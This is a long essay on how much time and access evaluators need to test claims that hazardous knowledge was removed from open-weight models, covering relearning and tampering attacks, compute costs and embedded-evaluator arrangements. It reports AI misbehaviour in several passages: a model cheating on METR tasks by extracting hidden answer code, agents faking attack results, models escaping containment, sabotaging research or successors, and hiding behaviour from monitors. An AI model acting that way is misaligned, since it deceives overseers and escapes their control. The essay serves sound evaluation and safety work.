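O'Brien and colleagues ran a more extensive tampering attack than any earlier one they knew of. They fine-tuned filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters on the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. Two passes took close to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The filtered models showed what the researchers call substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit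 breaking, the leading alternative, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

The researchers acknowledge most of the result's limits. They trained the models only until an unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology, so all of them are weak for their size. Better attacks than theirs probably exist. No model they tested, filtered or not, resisted fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. They also say that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. That is plausible for now, but it depends on the topic, and they leave open how much effort such a dataset takes.

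*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a reply published in October 2026, argues that the resistance is an artefact of how the model is parameterised. Many different sets of weights can make a network compute the same outputs. In a simple network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but the same training step then changes the network by a different amount. The paper reports that a change of this general kind can, with little compute, reproduce the filtered model's apparent resistance in the unfiltered model. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account.

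If that is right, the number of steps a model withstands depends partly on the form in which its weights are expressed, and an attacker might be able to change that form first. Evaluators would have to vary the form of the weights as well as the training settings, which would lengthen the audit. The paper also constructs a case in which the weights are independent of the harmful data, yet the capability returns in a single step. This supports Deeb and Roger's point that the speed of relearning alone cannot show whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model.

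Other recent work suggests that developers can make knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, between ordinary training steps, pushed them away from medical knowledge. They measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict new medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with this method needed more than 20 times as much as one trained with filtering alone. If the method works on larger models, evaluators will need much longer runs to find out how much training restores the knowledge.

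### Working out the machine time

A common rule puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 300 million tokens, as in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, this gives

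$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second takes about 8.6 hours to do this. The table applies the same rule to shorter runs and to a model with 400 billion parameters. Each step uses 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used.

| Length of each run | One run, 6.9B model, 1 processor | 150 runs, 6.9B model, 64 processors | 150 runs, 400B model, 64 processors | 150 runs, 400B model, 512 processors |
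|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps (6.6 million tokens) | 11 minutes | 27 minutes | 26 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 steps (33 million tokens) | 57 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.3 days | 16 hours |
| 300 million tokens | 8.6 hours | 20 hours | 49 days | 6 days |

These times are optimistic. They assume a speed of about 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100 or H200, which is fast for fine-tuning. They also assume that the work divides perfectly among the processors and that no run crashes, and they exclude the time needed to test each fine-tuned model.

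Two things could reduce the arithmetic in these runs. The first is LoRA, which saves up to about a third because it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. The second is testing a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. The 400-billion-parameter model is dense, meaning it uses all of them, but the rule counts only the parameters used. A model that used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token would need about a tenth of the arithmetic, though it would still take up as much memory.

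The one real measurement to compare with the estimate comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who give a time of about 17 hours on two H200s for their fine-tuning attacks, or 34 processor-hours. If that covers all four runs on a model, each took 8.5 processor-hours, very close to the estimate. If it covers a single run, the processors ran at only about a quarter of the assumed speed. The longest sweep of the small model would then take a little over three days instead of 20 hours, and the longest sweep of the large model would take 24 days on 512 processors.

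The cost of these tests is a minor problem for small models but a serious one for large models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which tests models trained on protein sequences instead of text, puts one full fine-tuning attack at close to 10 H200-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. At the same hourly rate, the 150 longest runs would cost about $6,500 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and $375,000 for the 400-billion-parameter one.

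Resistance like that in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would raise all these figures. If a 6.9-billion-parameter model needed 20 times as much text, one run would take about a week on one processor, and 150 runs would take 17 days on 64 processors.

Evaluators could run all 150 settings for 200 steps, then continue only the ten most promising to 300 million tokens. For the 400-billion-parameter model on 64 processors, this takes a little over four days of machine time, compared with 49 days for running every setting to the end. But the settings that recover knowledge fastest at the start may not recover the most in the end.

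### What fits in three days, a week and a month

The windows below are in calendar time and include the human work, so a one-week window has only five working days. In every case, the evaluators have their code ready before access begins.

| Window | Model with under 10 billion parameters | Dense model with about 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | Attacks that need no fine-tuning; 150 relearning runs of up to 1,000 steps, using existing questions | Attacks that need no fine-tuning; a few relearning runs of 200 steps |
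| A week | The same, plus some runs of 300 million tokens, a control model and a short report | 150 runs of 200 steps on 64 processors, or of 1,000 steps on 512 |
| A month | The full sweep at 300 million tokens, repeats on a second checkpoint, and possibly a modest new set of questions | The full sweep at 300 million tokens on 512 processors, or the ten most promising settings on 64 |

In three days, evaluators have a good chance of catching unlearning that fails within a few hundred steps, as most of the methods researchers had tested by 2025 did. They have little time to investigate an odd result, and if access takes two days to set up, they may not finish even the short runs.

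A week is enough for a reasonable relearning audit of a small model if a benchmark already covers the topic. The full 300-million-token sweep could also run in that time, but the evaluators would struggle to score 150 more models and follow up on the results. For a large model, a week allows a good search for knowledge that returns quickly, but only a handful of runs of the sort of test that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

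Evaluators can run that longer test in a month at either model size, although the full sweep on the large model needs 512 processors, and even that many might not be enough if they run at the slower speed. Designing an adaptive attack takes additional time. If the topic has no benchmark, evaluators also have to write and check the questions, which could take up most of the month before they fine-tune anything.

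## Are a few days enough to rule out recovery?

In a few days, evaluators can often show that a developer removed knowledge badly, but they can rarely support a strong claim that the knowledge is gone. Most of the unlearning methods that researchers had tested by 2025 would have failed a short relearning test, and once a sound test recovers the knowledge, more days of testing add little. The dispute is about what to conclude when evaluators recover nothing.

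UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, although it was testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, not what it knew. In results published by Anthropic, UK AISI reported that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% and 60% for two earlier Claude models. It found no sabotage, but warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when nobody was likely to notice, and that the tests covered a limited number of scenarios and only one kind of sabotage. Evaluators can get a usable refusal rate from three days of existing tests, but they learn much less about situations they had no time to construct.

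### Why an adaptive attack takes longer

Attack papers seldom report how long the work took, so the times here are estimates. They are for two or three experienced people who have the weights of a small model and are unfamiliar with the removal method.

The team first spends a day or two reading the method's description and code and seeing how the model behaves on the removed topic. It then needs an idea about where the method might be weak, which it may find in an hour or not at all. The idea mattered more than computing power in the case of GCG, the automated prompt search that failed against Li and colleagues' unlearned model. GCG normally looks for prompts that make a model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, which suits a model that knows the answer but refuses to give it, but not one whose scrambled activations produce gibberish. Łucki and colleagues therefore needed to change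 the search's objective rather than run it for longer.

Turning an idea into code takes another one to three days, and debugging takes one or two more. Debugging is hard to hurry because a buggy attack and a successful removal both leave the score near 25%. It helps to try the attack first on a model that certainly has hidden knowledge, such as one unlearned with a method that other researchers have already broken. If the attack recovers nothing there, it probably has a bug. Running it on the real target and interpreting the result takes up to another day.

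By this estimate, a first attempt takes four to eight working days and each later one perhaps two to four, since the team has already done the reading. A team with a week's access can make one attempt at best, with no time to revise it, while a team with 20 working days can make four to nine.

### What evaluators have written about their time limits

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. That is enough time for basic prompting, public benchmarks and tools the evaluators already have, which give a rough idea of what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues base this judgement on evaluation reports, research and conversations with experts. They did not run an experiment in which comparable teams tested the same model for one week and for four. They also assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer evaluation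 also means more expert hours.

Their judgement fits what evaluators have written about their own work. When METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It was unsure because a small amount of work on the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

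METR had a similar reservation about o3 in 2025. It tested the model only with simple scaffolds and in a relatively short time, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Its window of two to three weeks was long by the standards of the time.

These statements concern skill at long tasks, but the same reasoning applies to removed knowledge: a score that evaluators reach with little effort is a lower bound. An underestimate matters more for a removal claim because the developer is claiming that the upper bound is close to chance. An estimate of a model's programming ability is still useful if it is a fifth too low, but the same error in estimating recoverable biology knowledge may lead the evaluator to endorse a false claim.

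Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic said in a joint statement that readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

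That was a good decision, since Apollo could have published "no egregious misalignment found" and let readers make too much of it. But an evaluator of a removal claim doesn't always have to withhold its findings. If a model withstands 150 well-chosen relearning runs, that is evidence against the easiest kinds of recovery, even if nobody has had time to study the removal method. The evaluator can report that result and add that no one tried an adaptive attack.

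### When more days would not help

Some limits on testing have little to do with how much time evaluators get. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. More runs would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not settle how to count the cheating.

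METR also worried that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from their developer's monitoring. It wrote that nobody could check this in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise objects to testing only the final checkpoint, partly because of problems that a longer window would not solve, such as weaknesses in the company's procedures and controls.

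The same is true of knowledge removal. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot run a relearning test, whether they have three days or three months. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine the type of access, the information provided, and the time allowed. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to removal claims.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time | Removal tests it permits |
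|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without refusal training, with reasoning visible | Excluded topics and sources, and any dual-use topics included | At least 20 business days | Benchmark questions, rephrasing, jailbreaks |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and answer probabilities | The same | At least 20 business days | Also standard WMDP scoring and relearning tests |
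| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Also the contents of the datasets and how the developer filtered them | More than 20 business days | Also attacks on activations and most adaptive attacks |

Every level allows at least the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, so nearly all the windows with a published length are too short for even the lowest level. Under the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are also often necessary for substantially novel systems, according to miclchen. A model that relies on a new removal method would seem to count as one.

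The scheme is less suited to claims about filtering. An evaluator with AL2 access learns which topics the developer excluded, but not how the filter worked or how much unwanted text got past it. Anyone checking a filtered model would want those details first, because they suggest where leftover knowledge might be. Charnock and colleagues list estimates of how much dual-use data got past the filter among the things a developer could disclose, but they leave them out of AL2 because no frontier company appeared to have shared that much.

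They also found that outside evaluators had not yet tried AL3-style access on closed models. The usual objection is that it could help someone steal the weights or reverse-engineer the model. This objection is much weaker for an open-weight model, since the developer is about to publish the weights. An early leak would still matter if the audit might lead the developer to cancel the release, but secure premises or a controlled interface can reduce that risk.

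An evaluator with less access than the eventual attackers tests for the wrong threat. Shankar and colleagues conclude that only true forgetting, not suppression of a model's behaviour, meaningfully protects hazardous knowledge. Yet most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send queries. An attacker targeting an open-weight model can know its architecture, and often the unlearning procedure, before starting.

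Better access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. Charnock and colleagues point out that answer probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, and that good documentation helps evaluators interpret their results. But evaluators need time to read the documentation and use the deeper access, so neither helps much if a developer provides 200 pages and a gradient interface on Monday and wants a report on Friday.

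### Defences that failed after publication

Several confident claims about tamper resistance have not lasted. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two defences meant to survive fine-tuning. One was the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which its designers had already tested against many fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues weakened or defeated the defences with modest changes, such as shuffling the training data or changing the random seed, fine-tuning settings or prompt format.

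That result partly supports short windows, because none of those changes takes long to try. A team that tried a wide range of settings for a week would have had a good chance of finding the problem. The designers apparently had plenty of time, but their tests did not vary the right things. The result also means that a model's resistance to a few standard attacks is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, however many days the evaluators spent on them.

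Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They attacked 12 recent defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They tuned general search methods to each defence and used a lot of computing power. These defences were meant to control behaviour, not remove knowledge, so the success rates do not apply to knowledge removal, but there is probably a similar gap there between standard and tailored tests.

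Published challenges to knowledge-removal claims have taken from four to 14 months to appear. Li and colleagues published their unlearning method in March 2024, and Łucki and colleagues published attacks on it about six months later. Qi and colleagues answered the tamper-resistance paper after four months. The October 2026 reply to O'Brien and colleagues' result on filtered models came after 14 months. The work itself took less time than these delays suggest, since they include writing and the months before anybody tried. Still, each claim was open to public attack for much longer than a typical access window before a challenge appeared.

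There is better evidence on expert hours for jailbreaks than for tampering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long its experts took to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. Three days would have been more than enough to break either model's safeguards. But the time rose about fortyfold, and another rise of the same size would take it to 280 hours, or 35 eight-hour days. It is unknown whether knowledge removal will become harder to undo at a similar pace.

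### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

A simple model gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose there is a way to recover the knowledge and a team takes τ working days on average to find it. If the team is equally likely to succeed on any day it is still looking, the chance that it succeeds within T days is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - e^{-T/\tau}$$

If the team takes ten days on average to find the route, it has a 26% chance of finding it within three days, 39% within five and 86% within 20.

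Now let p be the probability, before testing, that such a route exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,e^{-T/\tau}}{p\,e^{-T/\tau} + (1-p)}$$

Starting from even odds, a clean three-day test lowers the probability from 50% to 43%. A clean 20-day test lowers it to 12%.

The ten-day average is assumed rather than measured, and the result depends heavily on it. Each cell below gives the chance of finding a route if one exists, then the probability that one exists after a test that finds none, again starting from even odds.

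| Average time to find the route | 3 days | 5 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | 63%, then 27% | 81%, then 16% | 99.9%, then 0.1% |
| 10 working days | 26%, then 43% | 39%, then 38% | 86%, then 12% |
| 40 working days | 7%, then 48% | 12%, then 47% | 39%, then 38% |

If the recovery route is easy, finding nothing in five days of testing is fairly reassuring. If it is hard, finding nothing in three days barely changes the odds, and even 20 days leaves considerable doubt. To bring the probability down to 5%, evaluators would need about nine working days in the first row, 29 in the second and 118 in the third.

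The result also depends on the starting probability that the knowledge can be recovered. Many unlearning methods have failed, so 80% might be fairer than 50% for a new one. If recovery takes ten days on average, a clean three-day test would then lower the probability to 75%, and a clean 20-day test would lower it to 35%. Someone who trusted filtering enough to start at 20% would end at 16% after the three-day test or 3% after the 20-day test.

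The model assumes the team could succeed from the first morning, which inflates the estimated chance of success, especially for short windows. If reading and setup take two days, a three-day window leaves one day for searching, and the chance of success falls from 26% to 10%. In a 20-day window, the same two days reduce the chance only from 86% to 83%.

The calculation also assumes that we know how hard a route is to find. Suppose instead that any route is equally likely to be easy (three days to find on average) or hard (40 days). The chance of finding it in three days rises to 35%, but the chance in 20 days falls to 70%. If a 20-day test finds nothing, the probability that a route exists is then 23% instead of 12%. The team finds most easy routes early, so almost any route still undiscovered after a month is a hard one, and extra days bring diminishing returns.

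For an open-weight model, it is little reassurance that a recovery route is hard to find, because people can keep looking after release. A three-day test has a 7% chance of finding a route that takes 40 working days to find on average. An equally skilled team that kept looking for a year after release, or about 250 working days, would almost certainly find it.

### Could preparation, staff or AI agents shorten the search?

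Preparation helps most with the setup time, as it did for SecureBio with GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators can keep a library of relearning attacks ready, along with broken models to check them on. If the developer describes its removal method a few weeks ahead, evaluators can apply it to a public model and practise on that. They could then do much of the work of an adaptive attack before the access window opens. Nasr and colleagues' success with general search methods also suggests that evaluators need not start from scratch each time.

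Setup time and overlapping ideas limit how much extra staff help. In the ten-day model, one team working for three days has a 26% chance of finding a route, and three teams working independently for the same three days have a 59% chance because they have nine team-days in total. But if each team needs two days to set up, the three teams have only three team-days left for searching, and their chance falls to 26%. Teams that have read the same papers are also likely to try the same ideas.

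AI agents can try, fail and revise much faster than people can, which is the most serious challenge to the view that adaptive attacks need weeks. Anthropic launched 20 auditing agents in parallel on Claude Opus 4.6, collected their findings in one file, had a model propose 20 new directions, and launched another 20 agents with access to the file. It repeated this about 50 times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. The agents found a weakness that a fixed list of prompts could easily have missed. The model reliably refused ordinary requests to synthesise controlled substances but sometimes complied when a request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question.

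Those agents worked by talking to the model. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, is a closer test of automated adaptive attacks. It had AI agents try to break published defences for image classifiers. The strongest agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so 13% is probably far too low for current agents. If agents cut the average time to find a route from ten working days to one, a three-day test would have a 95% chance of finding a route if one existed. A clean result would then lower the probability that a route exists from 50% to about 5%, so a short window could support a fairly strong claim.

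Agents write code quickly, but they do not make a 400-billion-parameter model any faster to fine-tune, so machine time would still limit the number of attempts on the largest models. Agents can also cheat. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An agent told to recover biology knowledge could raise the score by adding the test answers to the fine-tuning data. A control model would expose this. It is harder to check an agent's report that it tried 200 attacks properly and none worked, and a claim of successful removal would depend on such a report.

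Attackers can use the same agents once the weights are public. If agents make every search ten times faster, the route that took 40 days takes four to find, and evaluators have a 53% chance of finding it in three days instead of 7%. An attacker who starts on release day waits about a week, on average, instead of two months.

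## When should access begin, and to which version of the model?

Evaluators need several weeks with an earlier checkpoint, then about a week with the exact weights the developer will release. The earlier checkpoint gives them time for an adaptive attack, since developers seldom want to hold back a finished model for a month of testing. Evaluators still need to test the final weights because the developer will keep changing the model after that checkpoint.

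If evaluators recover the knowledge from the early checkpoint, they have a working attack that they can try on the final weights within hours. They learn much less about the release if they recover nothing, because a later step might bring the knowledge back.

### Late changes that can undo a removal

Between the checkpoint and the release, a developer may fine-tune the model to follow instructions better, merge it with another version, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. All of these change the weights, even though none is an attack.

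The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. Training on harmless text undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' tests and two unlearning methods in Singh and colleagues' tests. A developer who fine-tunes after unlearning could therefore undo the removal without noticing. Models trained on filtered data held up better, but they can still learn the subject if later training data isn't filtered the same way.

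Late fine-tuning can also hide knowledge by teaching the model to refuse biology questions, so evaluators need access to its answer probabilities or to a version from before the refusal training.

Compression undid several earlier unlearning methods, though not the one Singh and colleagues designed. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08. Four-bit storage allows 16 values, about 0.011 apart. If unlearning moved each weight by 0.001, only about 9% of the weights would round to a different value, and the rest would be stored as if unlearning had not happened. Eight-bit storage allows 256 values about 0.0006 apart, so the same change would alter the stored value. Evaluators should therefore test a model at every precision the developer plans to publish.

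Merging seems to have had less study than the other two. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average of two models' weights. If θ₀ is the model before unlearning, θ_U the model afterwards and α the share given to the unlearned one, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_U + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_U - \theta_0)$$

Averaging the unlearned model's weights equally with those from before unlearning keeps only half of the change that unlearning made. Evaluators would have to measure whether half is enough to keep the knowledge inaccessible. The same concern applies if the developer merges in a sibling model that never went through unlearning.

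UK AISI recommends testing at intervals over a model's life, including after significant changes such as fine-tuning for a specific domain, adding web search, or opening a fine-tuning interface. Even a little extra training may matter for a removal claim, as the quick reversal of RMU showed. However, that attack used text from the forget set, which a developer would presumably avoid.

### What evaluators can do before the final weights exist

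The developer and the evaluators can agree on the topic and the pass criteria before there is anything to test. A usable criterion might be that the model scores below 30% on a named set of questions after any of 150 relearning runs of up to 1,000 steps, and that it relearns no faster than a control model that never had the knowledge. "No dangerous biology" is too vague. Agreeing early makes it harder for either side to change the threshold after seeing the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo wrote it for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, but the design would also work well for a removal claim.

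Evaluators can build and debug their tests on earlier checkpoints. The developer can also rehearse the unlearning by applying the planned method to an unfinished model and giving evaluators the result. This takes little time, since unlearning a small model can take only minutes. The rehearsal lets evaluators study the method and start on an adaptive attack weeks ahead, but it won't show whether the final removal works.

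A filtered model allows an even earlier start, because the filter exists before training begins. Evaluators could examine the filter and search for unwanted text that got past it while the developer can still fix the problem without retraining. They would do better to search for the technical terms and sources that the filter is most likely to miss than to sample documents at random. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the documents are unwanted. But 0.1% of a 500-billion-token training set is 500 million tokens (assuming documents of average length), which is more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack.

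Evaluators can also test the filtered model at intervals during pretraining. A low score early on is weak evidence that the filter worked, since a half-trained model may score near chance on every difficult subject. For comparison, evaluators need an unfiltered model with a similar amount of training, though they may have to use a small one. If the filtered model starts to score above 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, either the filter is missing relevant text or the model is learning to guess from the options.

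Much of this involves material a developer won't publish, such as the forget set or the filter's exact rules. Apollo Research argues that an outside evaluator can review sensitive internals and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without disclosing the details. This arrangement suits removal audits well because a full list of what the developer removed would also show attackers what to put back.

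### The confirmation run and the hash

Once the final weights exist, the evaluators repeat the attacks that came closest to working, run a short relearning sweep, and add a test for each change since the earlier checkpoint. With working code and a small model, this takes two or three days. With a dense 400-billion-parameter model, the sweep alone could take more than a day, leaving little time for a second attempt.

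The evaluators also need to show that they tested the same model that the developer releases. They can do this by publishing a hash of the files they tested. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. After release, anyone can download the weights, compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

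Saving the same weights in another format or at lower precision changes the hash, even if the model behaves identically. A developer who publishes 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions therefore needs a hash for each, and the evaluators should have tested each. Someone also has to compare the released model's hash with the audited one. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 popular programs that developers use to download and install other people's code. Hashes or signatures could have revealed tampering, but only two of the 25 verified every package. Sites that host model weights could avoid the same problem by automatically checking files against the audited hash.

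Outsiders cannot hash a closed model because they don't have its files. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that nobody outside a laboratory can currently confirm that the system the laboratory tested is the one in use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that might help, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. If a provider gave evaluators such proofs during the audit and later gave customers proofs for the same commitment, both groups would know they had used the same model.

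Proving a response with Anthropic's prototype takes 70 to 95 times the computation of an ordinary response, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving the answers to all 3,668 WMDP questions would take about as much computation as 257,000 to 348,000 ordinary answers. Proving 100 of them, chosen at random after the model had answered, would take about as much as 7,000 to 9,500, which seems feasible for an audit.

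### Access during training

Evaluators have argued for earlier access for some time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities, because a company might misuse a powerful model internally or thieves might steal its weights. Theft is also a risk when a developer removes knowledge from a model, because the developer usually still has the original version with that knowledge intact.

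In September 2026, Apollo Research argued against testing only the final checkpoint, after OpenAI's own models had broken out of containment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo said such testing could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It added that a misaligned model might sabotage its successor during internal use, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. These are strong reasons to monitor training for loss of control, but weaker reasons to monitor it when checking a claim that knowledge was removed from an open-weight model, since the public gets only the final weights. Early access helps a removal audit mainly by giving evaluators more time.

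The companies have since moved towards embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's throughout development. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Anthropic had already given a METR team what it calls employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

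Most details of the OpenAI arrangements below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the terms at length, and from announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). A dash means that these sources do not give a figure.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Subject | Access to models |
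|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people, four months | whether models subvert oversight | selected models and training checkpoints, with tools and computing power for its own tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | monitoring and debugging of training runs | model internals |
| METR at OpenAI | — | misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | samples from that run's checkpoints |
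| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks from early December | quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | a handful of models, with raw reasoning |
| METR at Anthropic | six people | risk assessments | internal tools |

None of these subjects is knowledge removal. Goodfire comes closest to weight-level testing because its researchers analyse what happens inside the model, but they do this to improve training and alignment. Apollo's access to checkpoints and computing power might allow a relearning test, though OpenAI does not promise fine-tuning in its description of that access. METR's first published result under the new access at Anthropic concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also names SecureBio as an evaluator, and of all these groups, SecureBio works in the field closest to the knowledge that developers usually try to remove.

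Publication terms would matter for an audit that starts early. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If a similar rule applied to a removal audit, evaluators who recovered the knowledge from an early checkpoint might be unable to say so unless the attack also worked on the released version. Redactions could also limit what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. Other researchers can't judge a claim of successful removal without knowing which attacks the evaluators tried, so redactions on that scale would take away much of the claim's value.

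Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Evaluators could probably audit removal without the internal messages. Being unable to question the people who built the filter or ran the unlearning would be a bigger problem, since they are likely to know the weaknesses of their work.

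More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose conditions include editorial control, freedom from significant business ties, and openness about methods and access. For a removal audit, openness about access should include which checkpoint the evaluators had and whether they could fine-tune it.

### Starting the clock with a hash

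A promise of ten days of testing is of little use without an agreed start date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring developers from using a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until at least X calendar days after they file its hash with an auditor. Lawmakers would set X, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

The proposal involves three design choices. The wait can last for a set time or until the developer meets some condition. It can block public release, internal use, or the training of later checkpoints. It can start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one the developer deploys. annawang would block internal use but let training continue, partly because blocking training would encourage developers to select fewer checkpoints for testing. An auditor could allow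 early use of a particular checkpoint in an emergency.

The hash is useful for removal claims because it ties the waiting period to one exact set of weights. If the developer fine-tunes the model on day eight, the new version has a new hash and the waiting period starts again. This gives developers a reason to stop making changes, which a promise to test a "representative" checkpoint does not. Testing a similar checkpoint is especially inadequate for knowledge removal, because so little training can reverse the removal.

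As written, though, the rule would do little for a removal audit. It covers only internal use of model families that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a small open-weight model with its biology knowledge removed would probably fall outside it. Ten calendar days include only six to eight weekdays. The developer does the testing, and the auditor may have only a hash, which reveals nothing about what the model knows. Filing a hash also takes almost no effort, so a developer could file hundreds, let all the waiting periods run, and test only a few of the checkpoints properly. An auditor would also need the weights and a record of which tests the developer ran on the checkpoint behind each hash.

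Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for AI research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) instead proposes that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Starting the wait at public release would expose a closed model to many more testers. But if a developer claimed to have removed knowledge from an open-weight model, the public would test that claim only after the weights had been released and could no longer be recalled.

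### Dividing 20 working days

The timeline below splits 20 business days, the period in the EU's code of practice, between two versions of a model. It assumes three experienced evaluators, an existing set of questions, and an open-weight model that has undergone unlearning and has fewer than ten billion parameters.

| Working days | Version | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | a public model | Agree on the topic and pass criteria; practise on the developer's method |
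| 1–2 | earlier checkpoint | Set up access; record hashes; score the checkpoint, its pre-unlearning version and a control |
| 3–5 | earlier checkpoint | 150 relearning runs; a few much longer ones; compressed and merged versions |
| 6–13 | earlier checkpoint | One adaptive attack, with a revision if the first attempt goes quickly |
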